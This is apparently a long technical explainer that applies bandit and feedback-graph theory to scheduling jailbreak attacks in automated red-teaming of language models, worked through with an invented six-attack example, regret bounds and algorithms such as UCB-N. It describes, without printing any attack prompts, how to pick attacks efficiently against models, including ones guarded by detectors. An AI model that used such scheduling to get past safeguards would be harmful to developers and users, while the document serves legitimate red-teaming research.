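# Choosing which attack to test next in AI red-teaming when one result is informative about others: what graph-feedback bandit theory predicts and where it fails

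## Choosing the next attack as a bandit problem

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With a large language model, the attack is often a jailbreak, which rewords or wraps a request so that the model answers something its developers trained it to refuse. People did most of this work at first and still do part of it, but designing an exercise by hand takes time, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck. The post is about a model that the company trained to attack its other models. On one set of test scenarios, this attacker succeeded in 84% of cases, against 13% for human red-teamers.

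Automated red-teaming is a loop in which an attacker program sends a prompt, the target (the model under test) responds, and a judge (another model or a fixed rule) scores the response as harmful or not. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the average of these scores over all test cases, counting a harmful response as 1 and any other as 0. A probe is one attempt of one attack and its score. Some attackers, including OpenAI's, compose new prompts as they go. Others work from a library of known strategies, each of which can be applied to any request, so they only have to choose which strategy to try next.

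### The cost of trying everything

The simplest plan is to run every attack on every request and keep the attack that succeeds most often. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, estimate that this takes roughly 100,000 queries for 100 attacks and 1,000 requests against a single target. Ten targets under four defence settings would take four million. The same researchers worked at this scale with open-weight models, judging about 12 million responses from 15 of them, but they left commercial models out of their main experiments because of the cost.

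Attack libraries also grow faster than they used to. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turns a paper describing a jailbreak into runnable code in 28 minutes on average. They used it to reproduce 30 attacks and ran all of them against ten models.

Results from Fang and colleagues suggest that a team cannot test every attack once, rank them, and rely on that ranking for other models. Success rates against one recent model ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, and one attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Defences also change the ranking. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tried the same 30 attacks in a fixed order, starting with the highest historical success rate. This order produced a success within five attempts for 77% of harmful requests against one undefended model, but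 for only 19% when a detector guarded the same model. Old results are therefore a useful place to start, but a team has to keep learning about its current target, and each probe it uses to learn is one it could have used on the attack that already looks best.

### Arms, gaps and regret

Statisticians call this dilemma the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler has a fixed number of coins to play on a row of machines with unknown payout rates. In red-teaming, each machine, or arm, is an attack strategy, and a payout is a response that the judge scores as harmful. In the version that Shukla and colleagues use, each round brings a new harmful request, and the learner picks one attack for it and receives a 1 for a payout and a 0 otherwise.

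The running example is a small invented library of six attacks in two families. The numbers in the table are hidden from the learner.

| Attack | Mean success | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An attack's gap is the best attack's mean success minus its own. A2's gap is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The horizon, T, is the total number of probes in the campaign. With T = 600, a team that knew the table would use A1 every time and expect 600 × 0.50 = 300 successes.

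Regret is the expected number of successes lost by not using the best attack for every probe. In *Online Learning with Gaussian Payoffs and Side Observations*, Wu, Szepesvári and György (2015) write it as the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays it. A team that spreads its 600 probes evenly gives each attack 100 and has a regret of 100 × (0 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 120, so it can expect 180 successes instead of 300.

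The example gives individual outcomes a variance of 1/4 around these means. This is the variance of a fair coin scored 1 or 0, so it is right for A1 and too large for the others. The bounds of Wu and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which a yes-or-no score does not have. With a variance of 1/4, the average of 100 probes has a standard error of 0.05, so after 100 probes of each attack, A2 would still look better than A1 about 8% of the time.

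A red team could care about more than regret. When methods have similar success rates, Zhou and colleagues prefer the one that covers more of the space of attacks. Minimising regret does not reward coverage, so a learner with that objective stops using B3 as soon as it can.

### Two ways to choose

Always choosing the attack with the best average so far is risky, because a good attack that starts with unlucky results may never be tested again. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule reduces this risk by choosing the attack whose success rate could plausibly be highest. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes a system built for a red-teaming competition, explains the rule as observed performance plus a bonus for strategies that have been tested little. A common form of the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of probes so far across all attacks and n is the number for the attack in question.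 Suppose only two attacks have been tested, with 1,000 probes in total, and A1 has averaged 0.50 over 900 probes while A2 has averaged 0.40 over 100. Then A1 scores 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62 and A2 scores 0.40 + 0.37 = 0.77, so the next probe goes to A2. As A2 is tested more, its bonus shrinks and A1 is eventually chosen again.

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. The learner draws a plausible success rate for each attack from its current beliefs and uses the attack with the highest draw. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* represents the belief about each attack as a Beta distribution, a two-parameter curve over rates from 0 to 1. Both parameters start at 1 when there is no history, which makes every rate equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter, and each failure adds 1 to the second. After three successes and one failure,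 they are 4 and 2, and the mean is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the only other attack is untried, its draw will be higher one time in three, so it still gets tested sometimes.

Under both rules, a probe of A1 updates the learner's estimate for A1 but not for the other five attacks. If A1 and A2 are variants of one idea, this seems to waste information about A2.

### From one outcome to all of them

In the ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it played. In the opposite extreme, full information, it sees the outcomes of all the arms in every round. For example, an investor who puts all their money into one stock each day can see from the closing prices how every other stock would have done.

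Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, introduced a way to describe feedback between the extremes of bandit feedback and full information. They represented the options as nodes in a feedback graph, with an arrow from i to j whenever choosing i also yields information about the payoff of j. This extra information is called a side observation. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, describe bandit feedback as the graph in which each node has only an arrow to itself, and full information as the graph with every possible arrow.

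In the six-attack example, probing any attack reveals one outcome for every attack in its family. If the learner probes A2, it gets a new outcome for each of A1, A2 and A3 and learns nothing about family B. The graph therefore has two clusters of three attacks, with arrows only from each attack to every member of its own cluster.

How much this helps depends on the graph's independence number, usually written α, which is the size of the largest set of attacks in which testing one reveals nothing about the others. In the example, α is 2. The set {A1, B1} qualifies because its two attacks belong to different families, but any set of three would include two attacks from the same family. For the same six attacks, α is 6 under bandit feedback and 1 under full information.

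A count of probes shows why this is the number to watch. Suppose the team wants 100 samples of every attack before it settles on one, and spreads its probes evenly within whatever group it is sampling:

- Under bandit feedback it needs 600 probes, at a regret of 120.
- With the two families it needs 100 probes in each. Those in family A cost 0.10 on average and those in family B cost 0.30, so the regret is 10 + 30 = 40.
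- Under full information 100 probes suffice, at an average cost of 0.20 each, and the regret is 20.

The regrets are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, the same as the independence numbers. The ratios match exactly because the families are equal in size and the plan is crude. A better learner would drop family B long before taking 100 samples from it.

Mannor and Shamir proved that when all arrows in a fixed graph run both ways, the worst-case regret grows as √(αT), up to a logarithmic factor. Alon and colleagues later classified every fixed graph, including those in which a learner does not see the outcome of its own choice. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the remaining logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds.

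By that formula, the families improve the worst case from √(6T) to √(2T), a factor of about 1.7, where the count of probes gave a factor of 3. The factors differ because the count uses the six success rates in the table, while the square root is a minimax bound, which assumes the payoffs that would hurt the best possible learner most for each graph and horizon. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs: The True Shape of Regret* (2023) points out that the 2011 lower bound holds only when T is larger than 374α³, where α is the independence number. For the six attacks, that means more than 374 × 8 = 2,992 probes, which a funded team could afford. With an independence number of 30, it would mean about ten million.

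### A sample or a guess

All of this assumes that a side observation is in effect a real sample of the other attack's payoff. Mannor and Shamir require it to be an unbiased estimate of the other option's reward. Wu and colleagues allow it to be noisier than a direct observation, but its mean must equal the mean payoff of the option it describes. If the learner in the example probes A1 repeatedly, its side observations of A3 average out to 0.30, the true value for A3.

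A red team that probes A1 gets one response to one prompt. To observe an outcome for A3, it has to run A3 as well, which takes another query to the target. Without that query, the team can usually only guess from the similarity between the two attacks that a success with A1 makes a success with A3 more likely. If it counts A1's results as results for A3, its estimate for A3 will settle at 0.50, which is off by 0.20, and more probes of A1 will only make the team more confident in the wrong estimate.

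The founding paper, by Mannor and Shamir, is a little loose on this point. One of its motivating examples is a website that shows one ad at a time. A visitor who clicks on an ad for a holiday in Hawaii would probably have clicked on a similar one, whereas a click on an ad for running shoes suggests little about wheelchair accessories. This argument relies on resemblance, and it meets the paper's formal definition only if someone can convert the click into an unbiased estimate for the ad the visitor never saw.

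*Bandits on Graphs and Structures* (Valko, 2016) distinguishes two situations, both of which can speed up learning. In one, neighbours on the graph have similar payoffs, but the learner sees only the payoff of the node it chose, as when a service recommends a film and receives a rating for that film alone. In the other, the learner also observes the payoffs of the chosen node's neighbours. In the first situation, the regret bound depends on the effective dimension, which reflects how few smooth patterns are needed to describe the payoffs over the graph, and not on the independence number, α. Strictly, then, the bounds based on α do not apply to a red team whose graph only links attacks that look alike.

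Existing systems handle relations between attacks in other ways, or not at all. *RedTWIZ* and *Red-Bandit* (2025) treat attack strategies or styles as separate arms. Zhou and colleagues have a language model pick attacks using a memory of past success rates, and *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) infers links between attacks from their text. No published red-teaming system appears to run an algorithm designed for feedback graphs, so applying the graph-feedback bounds to red-teaming is a deduction from the theory.

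## The Gaussian side-observation model and its lower bounds

Wu and colleagues model the precision of each side observation, which a feedback graph does not show. Their model has K attacks with unknown mean payoffs θ₁, θ₂ and so on, each between 0 and a limit D, which is 1 for success rates. When the learner probes attack i, it receives one observation for every attack j, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean θⱼ and variance σ²ᵢⱼ. Probing i gives a precise reading of j if this variance is small and no information about j if it is infinite.

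The learner starts out knowing all the variances but none of the means. Under bandit feedback, testing an attack gives a finite-variance observation of that attack only. Under full information, every variance is finite. For the six attacks in two families, the variance is 1/4 when both attacks belong to the same family and infinite otherwise.

The model also assumes that the observations from one probe are independent of each other. If A1 does better than its average in some round, A2 must be no more likely to do well in that round. A team that runs A1 and A2 on the same request would violate this assumption whenever some requests are easier than others.

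### Why a bound needs a condition on the learner

A lower bound on regret is a loss that no learner can avoid. No positive lower bound can hold for a single table of success rates. In the six-attack example, a learner that uses A1 for every probe and ignores the outcomes has zero regret, because A1 happens to be the best attack. If B1's success rate were 0.60, the same learner would lose 0.10 per probe for the whole campaign.

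Theorists rule out learners that do well only by a lucky guess by requiring reasonable performance for every possible set of means. One version of this requirement, called consistency, is that regret must grow more slowly than any positive power of T, even T^0.01, whatever the means are. Consistency constrains regret only as T goes to infinity, so it places no restriction on a campaign of 1,000 probes. For fixed horizons, Wu and colleagues instead assume that the learner's regret is at most a bound B for every possible set of means.

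Under either condition, the proof compares the true environment with one in which a single mean has been changed so that a different attack is best. A learner that rarely collects information about the changed attack sees almost the same data in both environments, so it behaves almost the same way in both and must do badly in at least one. To do well in both, it has to collect enough data to tell the environments apart.

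The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well data can tell two environments apart. It is the average logarithm of how much more probable the data are in the environment that produced them than in the other one. For two Gaussians with variance σ² whose means differ by ε, it is ε²/(2σ²). Atsidakou, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations*, add this up over a whole campaign. When only the mean of attack k changes, by ε, the total is

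KL = Σᵢ E[Nᵢ] × ε² / (2σ²ᵢₖ),

where E[Nᵢ] is the expected number of probes of attack i. Attacks that reveal nothing about k have an infinite variance in this formula, so they add nothing.

For example, B1 has a mean of 0.30 and would become the best attack if its mean were just above 0.50. The change is ε = 0.20, so each probe in family B adds 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 to the KL divergence, and each probe in family A adds 0.

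To find how large the total must be, consider the event that B1 receives more than half of the T probes. With the true means, this is a mistake that loses at least 0.20 × T/2 successes. With the changed means, the mistake is to give B1 half of the probes or fewer, and the loss is also proportional to T. For a consistent learner, the probability of each mistake must therefore shrink almost as fast as 1/T. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the two probabilities add up to at least ½e^(−KL), so the KL divergence has to reach about ln T. This takes ln T / 0.08 = 12.5 ln T probes in family B, or about 86 probes when T = 1,000.

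### The cheapest way to learn enough

The same argument applies to each of the other attacks. Write the number of probes of attack i as cᵢ ln T, and its gap as dᵢ. The asymptotic lower bound on regret is then ln T times the solution of a linear program, which is a minimisation in which the cost and all the constraints are linear:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢ/σ²ᵢⱼ ≥ 2/dⱼ² for every attack j.

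The best attack's gap is zero, so its constraint uses the runner-up's gap. With a variance of 1/4, an attack with gap d needs 0.5/d² observations per unit of ln T.

| Attack | Gap | Observations needed per unit of ln T | Cost if the attack reveals only itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.00 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 12.5 | 2.50 |
| B1 | 0.20 | 12.5 | 2.50 |
| B2 | 0.30 | 5.6 | 1.67 |
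| B3 | 0.40 | 3.1 | 1.25 |

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to test each attack separately. The resulting losses add up to about 12.9 × ln T, so the bound at T = 1,000 is 12.9 × 6.91, or about 89 lost successes.

With the family graph, every probe of A1 also produces an observation of A2 and one of A3. A1's gap is zero, so the learner can probe it often enough to meet all three constraints for family A without losing any expected successes. Family B needs 12.5 observations per unit of ln T to meet B1's constraint, which is more than enough for B2 and B3. Probing B1 itself provides these observations with the smallest loss, 0.20 expected successes per probe. The coefficient is therefore 12.5 × 0.20 = 2.5, and the bound at T = 1,000 falls to about 17 lost successes.

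The families thus reduce the bound by a factor of about 5.2, although they reduce the independence number only from 6 to 2. The extra reduction arises because A2, the hardest attack to distinguish from A1, happens to be in A1's family. If A2 and B1 swapped families, the independence number would still be 2, but the learner would have to incur regret of 0.10 for each of 50 observations of A2, doubling the coefficient to 5. How much a graph helps therefore also depends on whether the close competitors are linked to the best attack, which a team cannot know at the start.

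Learning about family A adds some regret, but the amount does not grow with T. Suppose a learner used only family A and always chose the attack with the best average so far. With independent Gaussian observations, A2's average would be ahead of A1's in about 25 rounds in total, and A3's in about 6. The learner would lose fewer than four successes, however long the campaign. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that under full information this greedy rule's regret stays below a constant, while the linear program gives a bound of zero.

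### Observations of unequal quality

The constraints divide each probe count by a variance, so the same program covers side observations that are noisier than direct ones. Atsidakou and colleagues describe the result as a weighted number of samples, in which an observation with variance 1 counts a quarter as much as one with variance 1/4.

The asymptotic bound is misleading when observations are very noisy. Suppose that each probe of A1 also gave a reading of B1, B2 and B3 with some large but finite variance v. As T grows, A1 receives almost all the probes, so the noisy readings eventually satisfy every constraint by themselves and the coefficient drops from 2.5 to zero. In a campaign of 1,000 probes, however, these readings add at most 1,000/v to the weighted count for B1, and the program requires 50 × 6.91 = 345. They are enough by themselves only if v is below about 2.9, which is less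 than twelve times the variance of a direct observation.

A learner may also benefit from using an option that it knows is bad. Atsidakou and colleagues give the example of an arm that has zero reward but reveals every other arm's reward. In the six-attack example without families, this could be a diagnostic round, S, which shows one outcome for each attack but never counts as a success. S has the largest gap, 0.50, but the linear program's solution still uses it 5.6 times per unit of ln T. This provides enough information about B2 and B3, while A2, A3 and B1 also need direct tests. Adding S lowers the coefficient from 12.9 to 10.0. How often to use S depends on the gaps, which an algorithm that tries to follow the program has to estimate as it runs.

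### A bound for a campaign of fixed length

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies at a fixed T, rather than in the limit, to learners whose worst-case regret is at most B. The expected number of times a learner probes each attack under the true means limits how well it can distinguish them from another set of means, and so how differently it can behave under that other set. This implies a minimum regret under the other set. If that minimum exceeds B for some set of means, no learner that satisfies the condition can have those expected counts. The lower bound is the smallest regret under the true means among the expected counts that remain.

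The theorem is hard to use directly because it considers every alternative set of means and every way in which the counts could vary between campaigns. Corollary 3 changes only one mean at a time, which gives a weaker bound that one can calculate:

R ≥ min Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢ = T and Σᵢ cᵢ/σ²ᵢⱼ ≥ mⱼ for every attack j.

Here cᵢ is the expected number of probes of attack i, without the factor ln T. For an attack below the best whose gap is at least 4B/T, the requirement is

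mⱼ = max over ε of (1/ε²) × ln( T(ε − dⱼ) / (8B) ), with dⱼ < ε ≤ D − θⱼ.

Attacks with smaller gaps, and the best attack itself, have similar formulas.

For T = 1,000, a limit of B = 20 is fairly demanding, since σ√(αT) is about 22 for two families. For B1, the maximum is at ε = 0.55, which would raise its success rate to 0.85. The requirement is m = 0.786/0.304 = 2.59, and multiplying by the variance of 1/4 gives 0.65. The corollary therefore requires less than one probe in family B, a loss of 0.13 successes, while the asymptotic formula requires 86 probes, a loss of 17.

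The ratio between the two requirements is about 133, and it is the product of three factors:

- **Confidence (8.8).** The asymptotic argument requires the probability of a mistake to shrink almost as fast as 1/T, which gives ln 1,000 = 6.9. With B = 20, a learner can be wrong much more often. If B1's rate were 0.85, staying with A1 throughout would lose about 350 successes, so the learner could afford to do this in one campaign out of 18. With the corollary's constants, the logarithm is only 0.79.
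- **Size of the change (7.6).** The asymptotic argument raises B1 to just above 0.50. But if B1's rate were 0.52, a learner that ignored it for 1,000 probes would lose only 20 successes, which the condition allows. The corollary therefore has to consider larger changes, which take fewer probes to detect.
- **Slack in the proof (2).** The corollary's proof loses a factor of two in comparing the two environments.

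The true requirement is higher than 0.65. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves a tighter inequality for ordinary bandits, which extends to side observations through the KL formula above. It applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 that the learner's history determines, such as the share of probes that go to attacks other than B1. The KL divergence over the campaign must be at least as large as the divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads equal the quantity's averages in the two environments.

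Suppose B1's rate rises to 0.60. Each probe of another attack then loses at least 0.10 successes on average, so a learner with regret of at most 20 can use an average of at most 200 of its 1,000 probes on other attacks. That share is at most 0.20 in this environment but close to 1 under the true means. Distinguishing the two environments requires a KL divergence of about 1.55, and each probe in family B contributes 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. The learner therefore needs at least 8.6 probes in family B and must lose at least 1.7 successes, which is only a tenth of the asymptotic figure.

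The corollary approaches the asymptotic formula very slowly as T grows. Wu and colleagues show that if B grows as T^β, the corollary eventually gives (1 − β)/2 of the asymptotic bound, which is a quarter when B grows as √T. At a million probes, with B scaled up to 632, the corollary requires about 9 probes in family B, while the asymptotic formula requires about 173.

### When regret starts to look logarithmic

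Garivier and colleagues explain why the asymptotic formula overstates early losses. At first a learner cannot distinguish the arms, so it uses them about equally and its regret grows almost in proportion to T. Differences between the arms then begin to show, and regret grows as ln T only in the last phase, when the learner is confident about every arm. They add that many applications may never reach this last phase, especially when there are many arms.

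Their illustration has six arms with success rates of 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, which are plausible rates for attacks on a well-defended model. Averaged over 500 runs, the regret of Thompson sampling stayed below the asymptotic lower bound unless T was extremely large. For these rates the bound is about 16.3 ln T, or 112 lost successes in the first 1,000 probes, whereas a team that used the worst attack every time would lose only 45.

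The six attacks in the running example have higher success rates, but the same thing happens to them in a short campaign. Under bandit feedback with T = 600, the linear program requires about 855 observations in total, but the 600 probes supply only one each. The 89 and 17 lost successes at T = 1,000 are therefore best read as a comparison between two graphs, not as a forecast of what a red team would lose.

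For some graphs the asymptotic formula is too low instead. *Stochastic Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Marinov, Mohri and Zimmert, 2022) constructs graphs on which every algorithm, for some set of means, has regret about K^(1/8) times the formula's value unless the horizon is enormous. Like the four successes in family A, the excess does not grow with T, but it is much larger. For 70 attacks, K^(1/8) is only 1.7, so this result matters more for the theory than for a red team. It does mean that a learner cannot aim for the linear program's value at every horizon. The paper also shows that there is no single best finite-time regret, because an algorithm can lower the fixed part of its regret for one set of means by raising it for another.

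### Attacks whose own outcomes stay hidden

Minimax bounds do not depend on the unknown gaps. Alon and colleagues' *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* shows that how fast worst-case regret grows depends on how the learner can observe each attack. An attack is strongly observable if probing it reveals its own outcome, or if probing each of the other attacks does. It is weakly observable if neither is true but probing at least one other attack reveals its outcome. If no probe reveals an attack's outcome, the learner cannot learn whether that attack is the best, and the worst-case regret is at least T/4.

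In most red-teaming, every attack is strongly observable because the judge scores each response as it arrives. An exception could be an attack, C, on a deployed product, whose successes count towards the total but appear only in logs that the team receives after the campaign. If the team can also spend a round on a rehearsal, R, which shows what C would have done on a test copy but adds nothing to the total, then C is weakly observable, because only R reveals it and probing C or A1 does not. If C and R were the only two options, C would be strongly observable, since every other option would reveal it.

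The worst-case rates follow from a rough calculation. Suppose there are α unrelated attacks and one of them is better than the rest by ε. Finding it takes about 1/ε² probes of each attack, and each probe loses ε, so the total loss from searching is about α/ε. The loss from not finding it is about εT over T probes. The two losses are equal when ε = √(α/T), and each is then about √(αT), which is the rate for strongly observable graphs.

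Each observation of C requires a round of R, which loses a fixed amount however small ε is. The search therefore loses about δ/ε² successes, where δ is the weak domination number, the smallest number of options that together reveal every weakly observable attack. Here δ is 1. Setting δ/ε² equal to εT gives a loss of about δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million probes would lose about 1,400 successes in the two-family example and about 10,000 once the library includes C and R.

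Wu and colleagues' Corollary 4 recovers both rates from their finite-time bound, for every matrix that has at least one infinite variance. With explicit constants, the worst-case regret is at least:

- σ√(αT) / (8√e) if every attack is strongly observable and T is large enough
- (δD)^(1/3) (σT)^(2/3) / (73 (ln K)^(2/3)) if some attack is weakly observable.

The constants are so small that the bounds are not very informative for a short campaign. At T = 1,000 the first formula gives 1.7 lost successes for the two families and 2.9 for six unrelated attacks. With C and R added, the second formula gives 0.5, which is lower even though the problem is harder. The formulas are more useful for showing how losses grow than for estimating their size.

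Later work has refined both rates. *Understanding Bandits with Graph Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) replaces δ with a fractional version. Suppose three hidden attacks have three rehearsals, each of which reveals a different pair of them. Covering all three attacks takes two rehearsals, so δ is 2. If the team divides its rounds equally among the rehearsals, half a unit of each is enough, because two rehearsals reveal each attack, and the fractional number is 1.5. For some types of graph, including trees, the paper's upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of (ln K)^(1/3).

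For strongly observable graphs, *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) obtains a regret of √(αL*) + α, up to logarithmic factors, where L* is the total loss of the best option. In red-teaming, L* is the number of times the best attack would fail. A1 would fail about 500 times in 1,000 probes, so with two families (α = 2), √(αL*) is 32, compared with 45 for √(αT). If the best attack succeeded 94% of the time, √(αL*) would be 11. A red team facing a weak target can therefore expect much lower regret than √(αT).

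### How many probes the bounds assume

Corollary 4's bound for strongly observable graphs holds only when T is at least eσ²α³/D². With D = 1 and a variance of 1/4, this threshold is 0.68α³, much lower than the 374α³ in Mannor and Shamir's original bound. It still grows with the cube of α, the number of unrelated attacks.

| Unrelated attacks | Probes needed, Wu and colleagues | Probes needed, Mannor and Shamir | Queries to run every attack on 1,000 requests |
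|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 680 | 374,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 18,000 | 10 million | 30,000 |
| 70 | 233,000 | 128 million | 70,000 |

The last column scales down the estimate by Shukla and colleagues for 100 attacks. This budget is generous, since a team that can run everything has little need to choose, but it satisfies the condition of Wu and colleagues only for up to 38 unrelated attacks. A team that tries one attack on each of the 1,000 requests satisfies the condition for up to 11.

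The condition is needed because some attacks can reveal many others. In the proof, the candidates for best attack are unrelated to each other, and every other attack has a mean of zero. If one of these poor attacks reveals all the candidates, one probe of it can replace α separate probes. When the candidates differ very little, probing the poor attack still adds more regret than probing them directly, which adds almost none. In a short campaign, only larger differences matter and direct probes add more regret, so probing the poor attack can become the better way to get the same information.

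*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs: The True Shape of Regret*, by Kocák and Carpentier, shows that when one hub reveals all the other options and these are unrelated to each other, the worst-case regret for T below the α³ threshold grows as T^(2/3) instead of √(αT). With 70 such attacks and 10,000 probes, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives 464 instead of 837, so the older formula would overstate the difficulty by almost a factor of two.

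Without a hub, a red team can ignore the cubic condition. For K unrelated attacks with payoffs between 0 and 1, Garivier and colleagues show that worst-case regret over T probes is at least √(KT)/20 whenever T is at least K. A similar bound holds for separate families of attacks. If one attack in each family is a serious candidate and the rest always fail, each probe gives information about only one candidate, so the problem is at least as hard as a bandit problem with one arm per family. With 1,000 probes, the bound is about 13 lost successes for 70 unrelated attacks and about 4 for the same attacks grouped into seven families of ten.

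## Algorithms for a known feedback graph

Atsidakou and colleagues point out that if a red team knew the gaps, it could solve the linear program, use each attack cᵢ ln T times, rounded up, and then commit to the one that looks best. But the team is testing attacks because it does not know the gaps. The earliest algorithms for a known graph plan their exploration without using the gaps. Later ones estimate the gaps and re-solve the linear program as the estimates change.

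### Counting side observations

The smallest change to an ordinary bandit algorithm is to let it count side observations. *Leveraging Side Observations in Stochastic Bandits* (Caron, Kveton and colleagues, 2012) does this for the UCB rule. Its policy, UCB-N, keeps the usual bonus, but the count n in that bonus includes every observation of the attack, direct or side.

In the six-attack example, probing each family once is enough to observe every attack. From then on, all three members of a family have the same n and therefore the same bonus, so UCB-N only probes the current leader of a family. In an idealised run of 1,000 probes where every average equals the true mean, UCB-N probes B1 about 130 times and loses 26 successes. The same rule without side observations loses about 97.

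The guarantee improves much less than this. It relies on dividing the graph into cliques, which are groups where testing any attack also reveals the results of the others. Each clique contributes its largest gap divided by the square of its smallest gap, and the bound is 8 ln T times the total, plus a constant. Buccapatnam, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Reward Maximization Under Uncertainty*, restate the bound so that the cliques cover only the attacks that are worse than the best one. For the six attacks, the ordinary UCB bound is 207 ln T. Using the families as cliques gives a worse bound, 240 ln T, because A2 and A3 have such different gaps. The best division groups only B2 and B3 and gives 196 ln T. The side observations therefore reduce the guarantee by 5%, while they reduce the asymptotic lower bound by a factor of 5.2. Marinov and colleagues report that a later analysis of UCB-N replaced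 the cliques with the independence number but added some logarithmic factors.

A second policy, UCB-MaxN, uses the same index to decide which attack to observe, then probes whichever neighbour of that attack has the best average. When attacks fall into separate families, this changes nothing, because UCB-N already probes the attack with the best average in the chosen family. UCB-MaxN helps when an attack belongs to several overlapping groups. Neither policy will choose a poor attack just for the information it reveals. Both soon abandon the diagnostic round S, which reveals everything but never succeeds, because its average is zero.

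Caron and colleagues tested the policies on simulated film promotions in social networks, where each user is an arm and the user's friends supply the side observations. On dense networks, the policies learned between 2.2 and 14 times as fast as ordinary UCB. One baseline copied the chosen user's response to all of that user's friends, just as a red team might record A1's success as a success for A3 too. It had significantly higher regret than both policies, which used a separate response from each friend.

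### Covering the graph

Buccapatnam and colleagues plan exploration in advance. They remove the gaps from the linear program and minimize only the total amount of probing needed to reveal every attack at least once. The solution is a fractional dominating set. In the example the total is 2, one unit for each family. Without the gaps, however, the program weights B1 and B3 equally, even though B3's gap is twice as large.

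One of the two policies, ε-greedy-LP, explores with a probability that falls as 1/t and otherwise uses the attack with the best average. When it explores, it chooses attacks in proportion to this solution. Its guarantee holds only if the team supplies a number below the smallest gap. In the example, that number must be less than 0.10, so the policy explores at random for at least the first 800 probes.

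The other policy, UCB-LP, needs to know T but not the gap. It starts by looking for gaps of 1 and halves this target, Δ, each round. A round ends when every remaining attack has 2 ln(TΔ²)/Δ² observations, rounded up, and UCB-LP then drops any attack that trails the leader by more than about Δ. With T = 1,000, the first three rounds go as follows:

| Target gap | Observations of each attack | Total probes so far | Attacks dropped in the idealised run |
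|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 28 | none |
| 0.5 | 45 | 90 | none |
| 0.25 | 133 | 266 | B2 and B3 |

In the fourth round the target is 0.125, and UCB-LP stops using the graph because its rule switches to testing each attack separately once few attacks remain and the target is small. It allots 219 more probes to each of A1, A2, A3 and B1, although probing A1 would also reveal the results of A2 and A3 without any loss. These tests would take 876 probes, but only 734 remain. UCB-LP loses between 108 and 189 successes, depending on which family members it probes early on and the order of the last tests.

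Marinov and colleagues show how much the switch can increase regret. In their example, testing one hub reveals the results of many other attacks, including the best one, and all the gaps are equal and tiny. A good learner tests the hub until it has found the best attack. UCB-LP's regret is at least about K ln T times that learner's, where K is the number of attacks.

Both policies nevertheless did better than UCB-N and UCB-MaxN in simulations by Buccapatnam and colleagues on two parts of a social network, with 1,000 and 2,000 users. UCB-N did only slightly better than ordinary UCB in the same simulations. Caron and colleagues' earlier results were more favourable to UCB-N, but they were also weaker when the sparser parts of the networks were included.

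### Estimating the linear program

The first algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps the gaps in the linear program and replaces them with estimates. After observing every attack at least once, it takes the following steps for each probe:

1. It solves the linear program with the current averages and multiplies the solution by 4α ln t, where α is here a setting that must be greater than 2.
2. If the probes so far satisfy the resulting requirements, it uses the attack with the best average.
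3. If they do not, it checks whether some attack has very few observations compared with the amount of exploration so far. If so, it makes a probe that reveals the least-observed attack.
4. Otherwise, it probes an attack that has had fewer probes than the solution prescribes.

Step 3 is the forced exploration. Without it, a good attack that failed the first few times could appear to have a large gap. The linear program would then require few observations of it, so the mistake could last.

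Suppose the algorithm has made three probes in each family. A2 has succeeded twice; A1, A3 and B1 have each succeeded once; and B2 and B3 have never succeeded. A2 leads with an average of 0.67, which is 0.33 ahead of its closest competitors. For a gap of 0.33, the linear program requires 4.5 observations per unit of ln t. With α just above 2, the multiplier at t = 7 is about 15.6, so each family needs about 70 observations but has only three.

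The algorithm has to explore, and three observations of each attack are enough to avoid forced exploration under a typical schedule. It therefore next probes either A2, which appears to incur no regret, or B1, which appears to be the lowest-regret way to learn about family B. The pseudocode does not specify which. Suppose it probes A2 twice, and both times A2 and A3 fail while the side observation of A1 is a success. A1 now leads A2 by 0.60 to 0.40. Under the new solution, the algorithm should probe A1 instead of A2, and family A now needs about 220 observations because the gap is smaller.

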